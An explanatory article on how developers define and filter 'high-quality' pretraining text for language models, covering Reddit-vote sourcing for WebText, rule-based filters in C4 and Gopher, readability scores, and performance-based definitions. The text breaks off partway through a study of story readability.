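# What counts as good training data: trusted sources, features of the text, and the performance of the trained model

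## What data quality means, and three ways to measure it

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are mostly text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers often say that they train on "high-quality" text, and they discard much of what they collect to get it. But they use the phrase in different senses, and a page can be high-quality in one sense and not in another. Some mean text from a source that people trust. Others mean text with certain measurable properties, such as full sentences and little repetition. Others mean whatever text produces a model that does well on tests.

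### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write for a single position as

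loss = −log p(the token that actually came next).

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the document is the answer. This also teaches the model to predict whatever else the documents contain, including cookie notices and spam.

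Low loss is rarely the end goal, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. MMLU, a common one, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law. Jurafsky and Martin call accuracy on it a useful proxy, or measurable stand-in, for reasoning ability and factual knowledge. They also point out that MMLU is on the web and models train on web text, so a model may have already seen the questions, which would inflate its score.

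### Common Crawl, and why nobody trains on all of it

Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published snapshots of the web since 2008. Its August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole archive held around 250 billion pages in late 2023.

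Common Crawl's archive is large, but it doesn't cover the entire web and isn't a representative sample of it. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and that the archive is heavily skewed towards English. Common Crawl also keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it. Its policy is to curate little and let users choose what to keep.

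The users have good reason to be selective, because every token takes computing time and much of the raw archive is boilerplate and error messages. Albalak and colleagues report that in the raw text of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English dataset, the most common sequences of thirteen items were repeated characters, and one string of dashes appeared 11 million times. For Dolma, another open dataset, a check that pages were in English removed 61.7% of them before any check of their quality.

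A quality filter is any procedure that keeps some documents and discards others based on their quality. In their survey, Albalak and colleagues split each such procedure into two parts. A utility function gives each document x a number v(x), and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep x. For instance, if v(x) is the estimated probability that x is a Wikipedia article, the mechanism might keep x whenever v(x) is above 0.9. The selection mechanism is easy to choose, so all the judgement is in choosing v, and the field has little guidance on how to do that. Albalak and colleagues contrast a well-defined target, such as a particular language, with the "quite ambiguous" target of high quality. Common Crawl now offers quality labels from GneissWeb, an IBM project, alongside its raw pages, so a developer can use somebody else's v without considering how it was chosen.

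### A precise score can carry the wrong name

Choosing v gives quality an operational definition, one that says how to measure it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. For example, people measure the length of a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, so Bridgman concluded that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he let them share a name only if the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply.

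Philosophers now regard strict operationalism as extreme, and data quality shows one reason why. If quality were just the score that a filter assigns, the score could never be wrong. But developers do find wrong scores, so they must be judging the scores against something else.

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this gap. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call the idea one wants to measure a construct, and the procedure that stands in for it an operationalization. They ask whether the measurement is reliable (similar inputs give similar outputs) and whether it has construct validity (it measures what it is said to measure). Their example of unreliability is a statistical model that gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Filters seldom fail in this way, since a program that counts words gives the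 same count every time it runs on the same text.

Validity is the harder test. Some American health systems pick patients for extra care using software that ranks them by expected medical costs, as a proxy for medical needs. Costs are easy to record, but they also depend on a patient's access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black patients made up only 18% of those selected by one such model, because Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. Even if the model had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have failed to select the patients with the greatest medical needs.

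A common way to check a new measure is to compare it with established measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can mislead when the measures share a flaw. Scores for the risk of reoffending, for example, agree partly because they all count arrests in place of crimes. Similarly, two filters that both take Wikipedia as their model of good text will probably agree about most pages, but their agreement is weak evidence that Wikipedia was the right model. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) argues for applying these checks to claims that a dataset is diverse, for which there is no ground truth either.

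A deeper problem arises when people disagree about what the construct itself means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about what fairness is, and that anyone measuring a contested construct should first state which understanding of it they are measuring. Data quality seems to be contested in the same way.

### One web page, three verdicts

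Suppose a retired beekeeper's personal website has a page on treating hives for mites. The page has two paragraphs of explanation, followed by a long table of dates, doses and temperatures. Everything on the page is correct.

The page scores badly on source credibility, an approach that infers quality from where a document comes from and who vetted it. No editor or reviewer checked the page, and almost no other sites link to it. A dataset built from pages that Reddit users voted for would probably leave it out. If a national beekeeping association republished the page word for word, its score would go up.

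An intrinsic feature is a property that software computes from the document itself, such as the number of sentences, the share of digits, a readability score, or perplexity (how poorly an existing language model predicts the text). The two paragraphs would pass most rules based on these features. The table might not, because it is full of numerals and its lines don't end in full stops. A filter that works line by line could delete the doses and keep the introduction. Moving the page to a more reputable site would not change its score, and getting the doses wrong usually wouldn't either. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules like these rely on surface statistics and do not judge a document's content.

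Misinformation researchers make a similar distinction between source and text. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) separates signals in the content from signals in its context, such as a domain's reputation or the number of shares. But its content signals go well beyond word counts and include factual accuracy and the use of persuasion techniques.

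Downstream performance is how well a model trained on the data does on tests chosen in advance. To judge the beekeeper's page this way, a developer would train one model with the page and another without it, hold everything else fixed, and compare their scores. One page among billions would make no visible difference, so the developer could instead add or remove a million hobbyists' pages at once. The result would then depend on the tests, since such pages might help with questions about farming and do nothing for programming. Each comparison also requires at least one training run. Methods that need less computation may still involve training, because the only two ways to find out whether a rule works, according to Albalak and colleagues, are to inspect the kept and discarded pages by hand or to train a model and evaluate it.

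By Bridgman's condition, the three procedures should share a name only if their scores agree on pages where all three apply. Experiments can test whether they do.

Some recent proposals mix the approaches or fit none of them neatly. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores documents on eleven dimensions in four groups, including spelling and grammar, depth of knowledge, difficulty and factual correctness. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) treats poor quality as noise. It models each observed item as a clean item plus an error, so quality is highest when the error is zero. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is hard to say what the clean version of a web page would be. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes selecting data by the competence or moral maturity of the people whose behaviour it records. His proposal is closest to source credibility,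 with the source judged on ethics.

### Fitness for use

The disagreement over data quality is older than language models. In the 1990s, the specialists who ran business databases tended to equate quality with accuracy. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, borrowed a definition from manufacturing and called data high in quality when they are fit for use by the people who use them, which implied that those people should be asked what makes data good.

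They began with 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience, who came up with 179 attributes of good data. They then mailed a questionnaire to 1,500 business-school alumni, asking them to rate the importance of 118 attributes, and received 355 usable replies. A statistical analysis of the ratings reduced the attributes to twenty dimensions. Thirty more participants sorted cards naming the dimensions into piles, and the researchers dropped five dimensions that participants could not place consistently. The remaining fifteen fell into four categories. One of these, contextual quality, covers relevance, timeliness, completeness and a suitable amount of data, all of which depend on the task.

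The category that Wang and Strong named intrinsic contains accuracy and objectivity but also, surprisingly, believability and reputation, which most people would place outside the data altogether. (The sense of "intrinsic" used above is much narrower and covers only features that a program can compute from the text alone.) The researchers chose the label after the sorting was over. In the last round, the participants had put their cards under a description about agreement with "actual or true values", so the result may show only that people take a good reputation as evidence of truth, which is sensible when they cannot check every figure.

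Fitness for use also applies to data for language models, but it is harder to judge directly. The users in the survey could say what they needed, but the immediate consumer of pretraining data is a training algorithm, and the people who will eventually use the model have not yet asked it anything. Developers therefore have to infer fitness from what the finished model can do.

### Xie's argument: quality belongs to the process

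In *What is data quality?*, Sang Michael Xie, a co-author of the survey, defends the strongest version of this view. Xie argues that any measure of quality is fundamentally incomplete if it ignores the model's intended tasks. Good grammar and rich factual content seem like marks of quality because we want models to write prose and answer questions. Pages of scrambled passwords seem bad because we don't want models to produce them. Data for a legal model should look different from data for a mathematical one.

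Xie then asks whether quality belongs to a single document or to a whole dataset. Suppose a developer scores each document separately and builds a dataset from those with the highest scores. If the best page on the web exists in a million copies, a developer who wants a million documents will get only copies of that page. Xie grants that removing duplicates fixes this case, but the problem is more general. What a document adds depends on what else is in the dataset, and a score for the document alone can't reflect that.

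The obvious repair is to score whole datasets: train a model on dataset D, test it, and call the result DatasetQuality(D). Xie thinks this goes too far the other way. Two datasets drawn at random by the same recipe will get slightly different scores, and the difference is luck. The score also ignores a known regularity, namely that datasets of different sizes from the same source yield predictable results. What a developer actually controls is the recipe, which Xie calls the data-generating process. Its quality is an average over the datasets it might have produced:

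quality of process P at budget b = the expected value of DatasetQuality(D), for D drawn from P at budget b.

The formula includes the budget, meaning the amount of data and computing power, because sensible recipes change with it. A developer with a small budget will usually set a stricter threshold. The model design and training method also matter, but Xie holds them fixed, noting that people mostly assume that good data for one setup will be good for another. Without that assumption, developers could learn nothing from an experiment on a small model about which data to give a large one.

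One objection to choosing data by test results is that it lets the test into training, which breaks a basic rule of machine learning. Xie accepts that this is leakage and a serious problem for anyone who ranks models by benchmark scores. He thinks it matters less than it seems, because the real test is what happens when people use the model, and a benchmark is only a stand-in for that. He proposes keeping a second set of benchmarks out of the selection process and disclosing which tests guided it.

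The remedy works to the extent that the second set differs from the first. If both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, a recipe tuned on one could easily raise scores on the other without making the model more useful. Xie thinks the problem is worst in pretraining, because developers do not yet know everything they will want from the model, no collection of tests covers all its abilities, and the training text is so broad that it is hard to find material the model has never seen. His definition is easier to apply in the later stages of training, when developers know which behaviour they want.

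Defining high-quality data as data that yields high scores also makes some explanations circular. "The model scores well because its data was high-quality" explains nothing unless someone measured the quality on a different model or with different tests. And a developer with two billion new pages must still keep or drop each one, usually without training a model to find out whether it helps. Developers therefore still use scores for single pages as proxies for the quality of the process, and one readily available proxy is a record of which pages other people have already chosen to recommend.

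## WebText: trusting pages that Reddit users voted for

OpenAI used a record of this kind in 2019 to train GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they first tried Common Crawl but, like earlier researchers, found many unintelligible pages. One earlier team had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to its target test. OpenAI didn't want to assume in advance which tasks the model would face, and paying people to read the whole web would have been far too expensive. But users of Reddit, a site where people post links and vote them up or down, were already sorting web pages for free.

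### From 45 million links to 8 million documents

OpenAI turned the votes into a dataset, WebText, in four steps:

1. Collect every link from Reddit to another site that had at least 3 karma, which is roughly the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. There were 45 million of them.
2. Download the pages and extract the text from the surrounding code.
3. Leave out links from after December 2017, remove duplicates and apply some cleaning rules, which OpenAI did not publish.
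4. Remove every Wikipedia page.

Slightly more than 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI removed Wikipedia because of its overlap with other datasets, not because of its quality. Many datasets draw on Wikipedia, including some that OpenAI used for testing, and keeping it would have made the results harder to interpret.

OpenAI released neither the dataset nor the code, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open replica, OpenWebText. According to the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later project with the same aim, Gokaslan and Cohen removed near-copies by comparing short sequences of words and discarded documents of fewer than 128 tokens, leaving 8,013,769 documents totaling 40 gigabytes.

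GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. This is weak evidence that Reddit votes identify good training data, because GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI did not report results for a model of the same size trained on pages that nobody had voted for.

### What a vote records

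Radford and colleagues took 3 karma only as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Nobody asked the voters whether the page was true, and some of them may have read only the headline, so a well-made hoax could easily qualify. The threshold was also low, and the dataset made no distinction between a page with 3 karma and one with 30,000.

WebText leaves out pages that Reddit users disliked as well as pages they never saw, so a missing vote is harder to interpret. If a link has 0 karma, someone probably saw it and disliked it, but perhaps nobody on Reddit ever came across the beekeeper's page about mites.

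OpenAI wanted text in which people happen to demonstrate useful tasks, such as translating or answering questions, and whether the text was true mattered less. The paper lists sentences from WebText in which a writer quotes some French and then gives the English. One is from a news item about a Canadian candidate's deleted post, and a model can learn the translation from it whether or not the news item is accurate. The accuracy matters a great deal if people will ask the model about Canadian politics.

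### Peer review, community editing and votes

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general definition in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They worked with Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and needed a way to count good text so they could estimate when developers would run out of it. They admitted they had limited insight into what makes data good and deferred to practitioners, whose large training datasets at the time mostly contained books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They decided that all of this text had "passed usefulness or quality filters", and adopted that as their working definition of high-quality data.

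A definition based on what practitioners use will repeat any mistakes they make. It also covers three mechanisms that have little in common besides human involvement.

Professional standards, such as peer review, apply to scientific papers, news and open-source code. Relying on them assumes that the professionals are competent and that they check for things a language model's users will care about. A reviewer may check a paper's statistics carefully but ignore its unreadable prose. Most useful writing is also never reviewed. No journal would have considered the beekeeper's page, for example, so its lack of peer review doesn't mean that it failed.

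On Wikipedia, text counts as vetted once dedicated editors have left it in place for long enough. This assumes that informed people keep reading the article and that someone who spots a mistake will fix it. The assumption is safer for the article on the Second World War than for one on a small village, where a mistake could survive for years because nobody looked. An article's age alone therefore doesn't show whether many people have checked it.

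Voting is the least demanding form of vetting, since voters need neither expertise nor much time. A developer who relies on votes assumes that the pages people enjoy are also good pages for a model to learn from, and that the voters' interests resemble those of the model's future users. People can also vote only on pages that somebody has posted, so most of the web has no votes.

The definition had a large effect on Epoch's forecast. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at between 4.6 and 17 trillion words, compared with at least 70 trillion words of all text. They expected developers to exhaust the high-quality stock before 2027 if trends continued, but the rest only between 2030 and 2050. The earlier date matters only if unvetted text is a poor substitute for vetted text. They noted that the estimate could be wrong if, for example, somebody found better ways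 to extract good text from low-quality sources.

### What Reddit's voters chose

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted how many documents in OpenWebText come from each domain. Just 1% of the 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian lead with about 1.5% of the documents each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, is ninth with 58,000 documents, compared with 79,000 for Reuters.

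Some of this concentration would appear in almost any sample of the web, because the BBC publishes far more pages than an individual does. Gururangan and colleagues also describe mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the content, but their published figures don't establish this. The ten largest domains hold only about 11% of the documents, and blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news are also common.

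Gururangan and colleagues have stronger evidence about who was voting. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative. The links tend to appear in the busiest communities, such as those for politics and world news. They also cite research finding that viral media tends to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, which are poor grounds for choosing training data.

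Reddit's voters often chose pages that professional journalists had already edited. So even if WebText is good data, it is hard to tell whether its quality comes from the voting or the editing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText and later used it as an example of good text when building the filter for GPT-3's training data.

### Web pages against a curated collection

By 2023 most developers believed that a strong model needed books, papers and other curated sources as well as web pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested this by building a dataset entirely from Common Crawl. They kept English pages, dropped documents that were too repetitive or of abnormal length, deleted stray lines such as navigation buttons, and removed duplicates aggressively. These steps removed almost 90% of the original documents. The researchers also excluded Wikipedia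 and other commonly trusted sources, because they expected developers to add those separately, and they avoided filters trained on examples of good writing.

They then trained models of two sizes, varying only the data at each size. The smaller models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 27 billion tokens, and the larger had 3 billion and were trained on 60 billion. The scores below are average accuracy on six tests. The Pile is the main curated collection in the comparison, and only 18% of its text comes from web crawls.

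| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| Common Crawl, English pages | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same pages after rule-based filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, without duplicates) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat the Pile by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.9 at the larger. C4, an older dataset made only of web pages, also beat the Pile. Perhaps more surprisingly, the Pile beat almost unfiltered English web pages by only 0.7 and 0.5 points.

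However, much of RefinedWeb's lead came from cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues applied their filters and duplicate removal to the Pile, they discarded 66% of it, and the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, one point below its score when trained on RefinedWeb. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers don't need trusted sources to do well on these tests, but much weaker evidence that web pages are better than books and papers once both are clean.

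The result held in longer training runs. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, outperformed public models trained on the Pile and matched GPT-3 models. The comparisons included a 1-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the Pile themselves, so their training setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of tests probably favored the web pages over the Pile, which includes code and technical articles. The six small-scale tests cover sentence completion, pronouns, everyday physics, school science and yes-or-no questions. None of them measures whether a model can write a program or follow a research paper.

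RefinedWeb was also filtered partly by source. Before looking at any text, the researchers discarded pages using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly to remove pornography, gambling and fraud. They had to correct the list because common blocklists also included popular blogging platforms. A blocklist requires much less knowledge than a list of trusted sites.

### How developers use sources now

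Developers still use curated sources, but these now make up a smaller share of the training data. Web crawls supplied 27% of the data for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and 60% for GPT-3. According to *Organize the Web* (2025), Common Crawl typically makes up most of the data even when developers add curated sources.

Developers can also favour a source without excluding the others. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes selecting documents from reweighting domains, which means deciding how much to sample from each domain. Developers using curated datasets have commonly trained a model on the same trusted text up to five times. *Organize the Web* cites Gao and colleagues, who found that giving a model information about each page's domain during training improved its performance. With this method, developers don't have to decide which domains to trust.

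Selecting training data by whole sites can work badly. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined a method that ranks sites by how strongly models' ability to predict a site's text correlates with their benchmark scores. The method could drop wikipedia.org entirely, while it raised the Guardian's share of the data from 0.12% to 1.12%. On two benchmarks, the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly selected pages. A list of trusted sites has the same weakness, since it also accepts or rejects every page on a site together. The result doesn't test trust, though, because the method did not rank sites by reputation.

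Explicit reliability ratings would measure credibility more directly than votes do. Several exist, but the clearest examples serve other purposes. *CRED-1* (2026) scores websites with known credibility problems from 0 to 1, so that software can warn readers about misinformation. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) tested the judgement of finished models on 2,302 news sites that the company NewsGuard had rated reliable or unreliable. Coverage would be a serious obstacle to using such ratings for pretraining, since even a list many times longer would leave nearly all of Common Crawl's 40 million hosts unrated. *CRED-1* warns users to treat a missing site as unknown rather than reliable.

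Common Crawl's crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, so its archive is already selected for popularity before developers apply any filters.

### AI-written text in moderated places

A source's reputation is based on what it published in the past. WebText stops in 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT, and a developer who repeated the recipe today would be sampling a web with more AI writing. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) applied a detector to 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 9.35% of .com pages in early 2026, up from 1.09% in early 2021, when most detections were probably false alarms. The shares were much lower on .edu pages (1.03%) and .gov pages (0.76%), although the .gov figure amounts to about five pages out of 669.

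Those numbers include many old pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, Pew's figure was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite, which counted only articles and listicles, found that AI had generated about half of those published since early 2025.

Reddit seems to have had much less machine-generated text, at least until 2024. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined posts and comments in 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024. They found very little machine-generated text overall, with monthly peaks of 6.3% in a science question forum and 8.5% in one for teenagers. They counted conservatively, ignoring anything under 250 tokens and requiring the detector to be at least 99% confident. *Are We in the AI-Generated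 Text World Already?* (2024) also found less AI text on Reddit than on Medium or Quora up to July 2024.

More recent evidence is less direct. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 223,775 comments and found that machine-written ones had not increased faster in communities devoted to information than in others. That result does not rule out a rise across all of Reddit. Formal rules are too rare to offer much reassurance. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that the share of communities with a rule about AI content doubled between two surveys, but only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

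La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-generated and human messages within the same community and month, and found that the machine-generated ones scored about as well, and in a few cases better. The study looked at votes for comments, whereas WebText used votes for links to other sites, so the finding may not fully apply. Still, it gives developers little reason to expect that a threshold of 3 karma would keep out AI-written pages.

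Wikipedia has stricter rules, but there is more evidence of AI-generated text in it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. This is far below the 48% that Graphite found for new articles across the web two years after ChatGPT's release, though the two studies used different detectors and thresholds. New articles are also only a small part of the encyclopedia. But the flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional or one-sided.

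*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports a similar number from a narrower check. It was published by Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Wiki Education ran the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT.

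AI text also makes vetting harder. Sage Ross, a longtime editor quoted in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), said editors used to decide how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Chatbots let anyone produce such writing. They are much worse at matching a claim to a source that supports it, and an art historian on the same panel had found a mismatch of this kind in every flagged text from his courses.

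English Wikipedia's editors responded in March 2026 with a guideline against adding chatbot text, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*. But an editor who follows every rule could still summarise an AI-generated article, because the guideline can't remove AI text from the sources that Wikipedia cites. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 of them.

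An older snapshot of Wikipedia would avoid most of this, but it would leave out everything that has happened since. Wiki Education still accepts new text but no longer takes fluent prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. It runs the text through Pangram because it has found that flagged passages are likely to contain claims that their citations do not support.

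## C4, Gopher and CCNet: word counts, readability and perplexity

The simplest filters based on features of the text itself count things such as sentences, symbols and repeated lines. They take little enough computation to run on billions of pages, and they apply the same limits to a beekeeper's website as to the BBC's. Other filters use a readability formula, or a language model that measures how predictable the text is. The language model's scores depend on the text it was trained on.

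### C4: keeping lines that look like sentences

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the dataset that Google researchers built for their T5 models. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from Common Crawl's text for April 2019 and found that most of it was not natural language. They cleaned it with these rules:

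| Rule | Text it targets |
|---|---|
| Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus, buttons and headings |
| Keep a line only if it has at least 3 words | Stray fragments |
| Drop a page with fewer than 5 sentences | Error messages and nearly empty pages |
| Drop a page that contains any word on a banned list | Offensive language |
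| Drop a line that contains the word "Javascript" | Warnings to switch Javascript on |
| Drop a page that contains "lorem ipsum" | Placeholder text |
| Drop a page that contains a curly bracket | Computer code |
| Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage | Duplicates |
| Drop a page unless a language detector is at least 99% sure it is English | Other languages |

Raffel and colleagues don't explain each punctuation and length rule, so the targets given for those are the likely ones. They do explain the curly bracket rule. Curly brackets are common in programming languages and almost unknown in ordinary prose, and they wanted to remove code because it was unlikely to help with the tasks they planned to test, such as translation and summarization. The rule depends only on the text, but they adopted it because of how they expected the data to affect downstream performance. A developer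 who wants a model to write programs would have good reason to drop it. The rule also removes any essay on programming that quotes even one line of code containing a curly bracket.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of C4 with and without its rules, which show how much each stage removed. The English part of the snapshot had 1.1 billion pages and 1.4 trillion tokens. All the rules except the banned-word list removed 64% of the pages and 86% of the tokens, partly because the rules also delete lines from the pages they keep. This left 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, which the banned-word list reduced to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens.

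Some of the text that survived was not written by people. The largest source of tokens was patents.google.com, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Some older patents were scanned from paper and converted to text by software, which misspelled or dropped words, before they were translated. Even a garbled patent can easily satisfy the rules on punctuation and length, because it is full of complete sentences.

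### What the banned-word list removed

The list, titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to Dodge and colleagues, not to filter training data. A broad list does little harm in autocomplete, because users can still type a word that isn't suggested. In C4, however, one match anywhere on a page removes the whole page.

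Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist filter had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

The totals also imply that the pages the list removed were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule tends to remove long pages as well as offensive ones.

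The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of gender, race or religion. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore correctly removed most of the pages in this small sample, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

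The audit then looked at dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished dataset. Without the list, the share would still have been only about 0.11%, so most of the shortage must come from the web itself, from C4's other rules, or from the dialect model, which may well miss the dialect in writing more formal than a tweet.

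Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists at all. Hateful text often contains no listed word, and a word that is a slur from one speaker may be friendly from another.

### Gopher: limits on length, symbols and repetition

DeepMind's researchers cited the audit when they built the training data for Gopher, a large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced it, explains that they removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch filter because word lists were known to remove harmless text about minority groups. They also decided against a classifier that compares pages with Wikipedia or with links from Reddit, since it might favour some groups of people and erase some dialects. For MassiveWeb, the collection of web pages that supplied 48% of Gopher's training data, they chose rules that anyone could read and understand:

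| Measurement | Limit | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words | Stubs and enormous data dumps |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | Strings of codes or web addresses |
| Hash signs per word, and ellipses per word | At most 0.1 each | Hashtags and cut-off snippets |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% | Bare lists |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | At most 30% | Previews of other pages |
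| Words that contain a letter | At least 80% | Tables of numbers |
| Common words: *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have*, *with* | At least 2 of the 8 | Pages labelled English that contain no coherent English |

The paper explains only the common-word rule individually. It describes the general aim of the other rules as removing automatically generated pages, keywords meant for search engines, and social media posts without context or substance.

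Another thirteen limits deal with repetition. At most 30% of a page's lines may be duplicates, and those duplicates may contain at most 20% of its characters. The same two limits apply to paragraphs. The rest concern n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The most frequent two-word sequence may account for at most 20% of the characters, and the most frequent four-word sequence for at most 16%. For longer sequences, the limit applies to all the repeated ones combined, and it falls from 15% for five-word sequences to 10% for ten-word sequences. The researchers had noticed that repetitive pages tend to be uninformative. They also thought repetitive training text might be part of the reason language models of the time often got stuck repeating themselves.

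C4 would probably delete only the table from the beekeeper's page, but Gopher's limits apply to the whole page. Gopher would keep all of it if at least four out of five words contained a letter, and otherwise would delete all of it, including the explanation.

*Scaling Language Models* found in small training runs that filtering with the rules made models better at predicting other text. All such rules depend on the assumption that a text's surface features indicate how useful it is. This is fairly safe for rejecting pages, because a page without common English words is unlikely to teach a model much English, but much less so for accepting them, because the rules don't check whether a page is accurate.

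### Flesch Reading Ease

A readability formula uses similar counts to produce a grade instead of a pass or a fail. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known in 1948:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means easier text. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) call a text easy at 60 or more and hard below 50. They give two descriptions of a sunset over Manila Bay, one in a single 24-word sentence and one in two shorter sentences with plainer words. By the formula, the first scores about 52 and the second about 79.

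Consider the advertisement "Buy now. Save big. Get free stuff." It has seven words in three sentences, and each word has one syllable:

206.835 − 1.015 × (7 ÷ 3) − 84.6 × 1 ≈ 119.9.

That is easier to read than nearly any prose. The highest possible score is about 121.2, for text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. Yet C4 would drop a page with only this text, because it has three sentences and the minimum is five. Gopher's rules would also drop it, because it is far too short and contains none of the eight common words. Adding "Act fast. Call us." would satisfy C4's minimum, and the readability score would still be about 120. The formula and the rules measure different things, and neither measures whether the offer is worth reading about.

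### Does readable text train better models?

The 2023 TinyStories project gave people some reason to think that simple language helps models learn, as it seems to help children. It trained very small models on children's stories that a larger model had written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. The small models produced surprisingly coherent stories, and many readers concluded that the simple language was the reason.

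Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested that explanation by varying the stories' reading level but not the method of writing them. They had Llama 3.1 write one set of stories for small children and another for college-educated readers, with required words such as "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral". Each set had about a billion tokens. They then trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters on each set and had a language model rate the coherence of what these models wrote.

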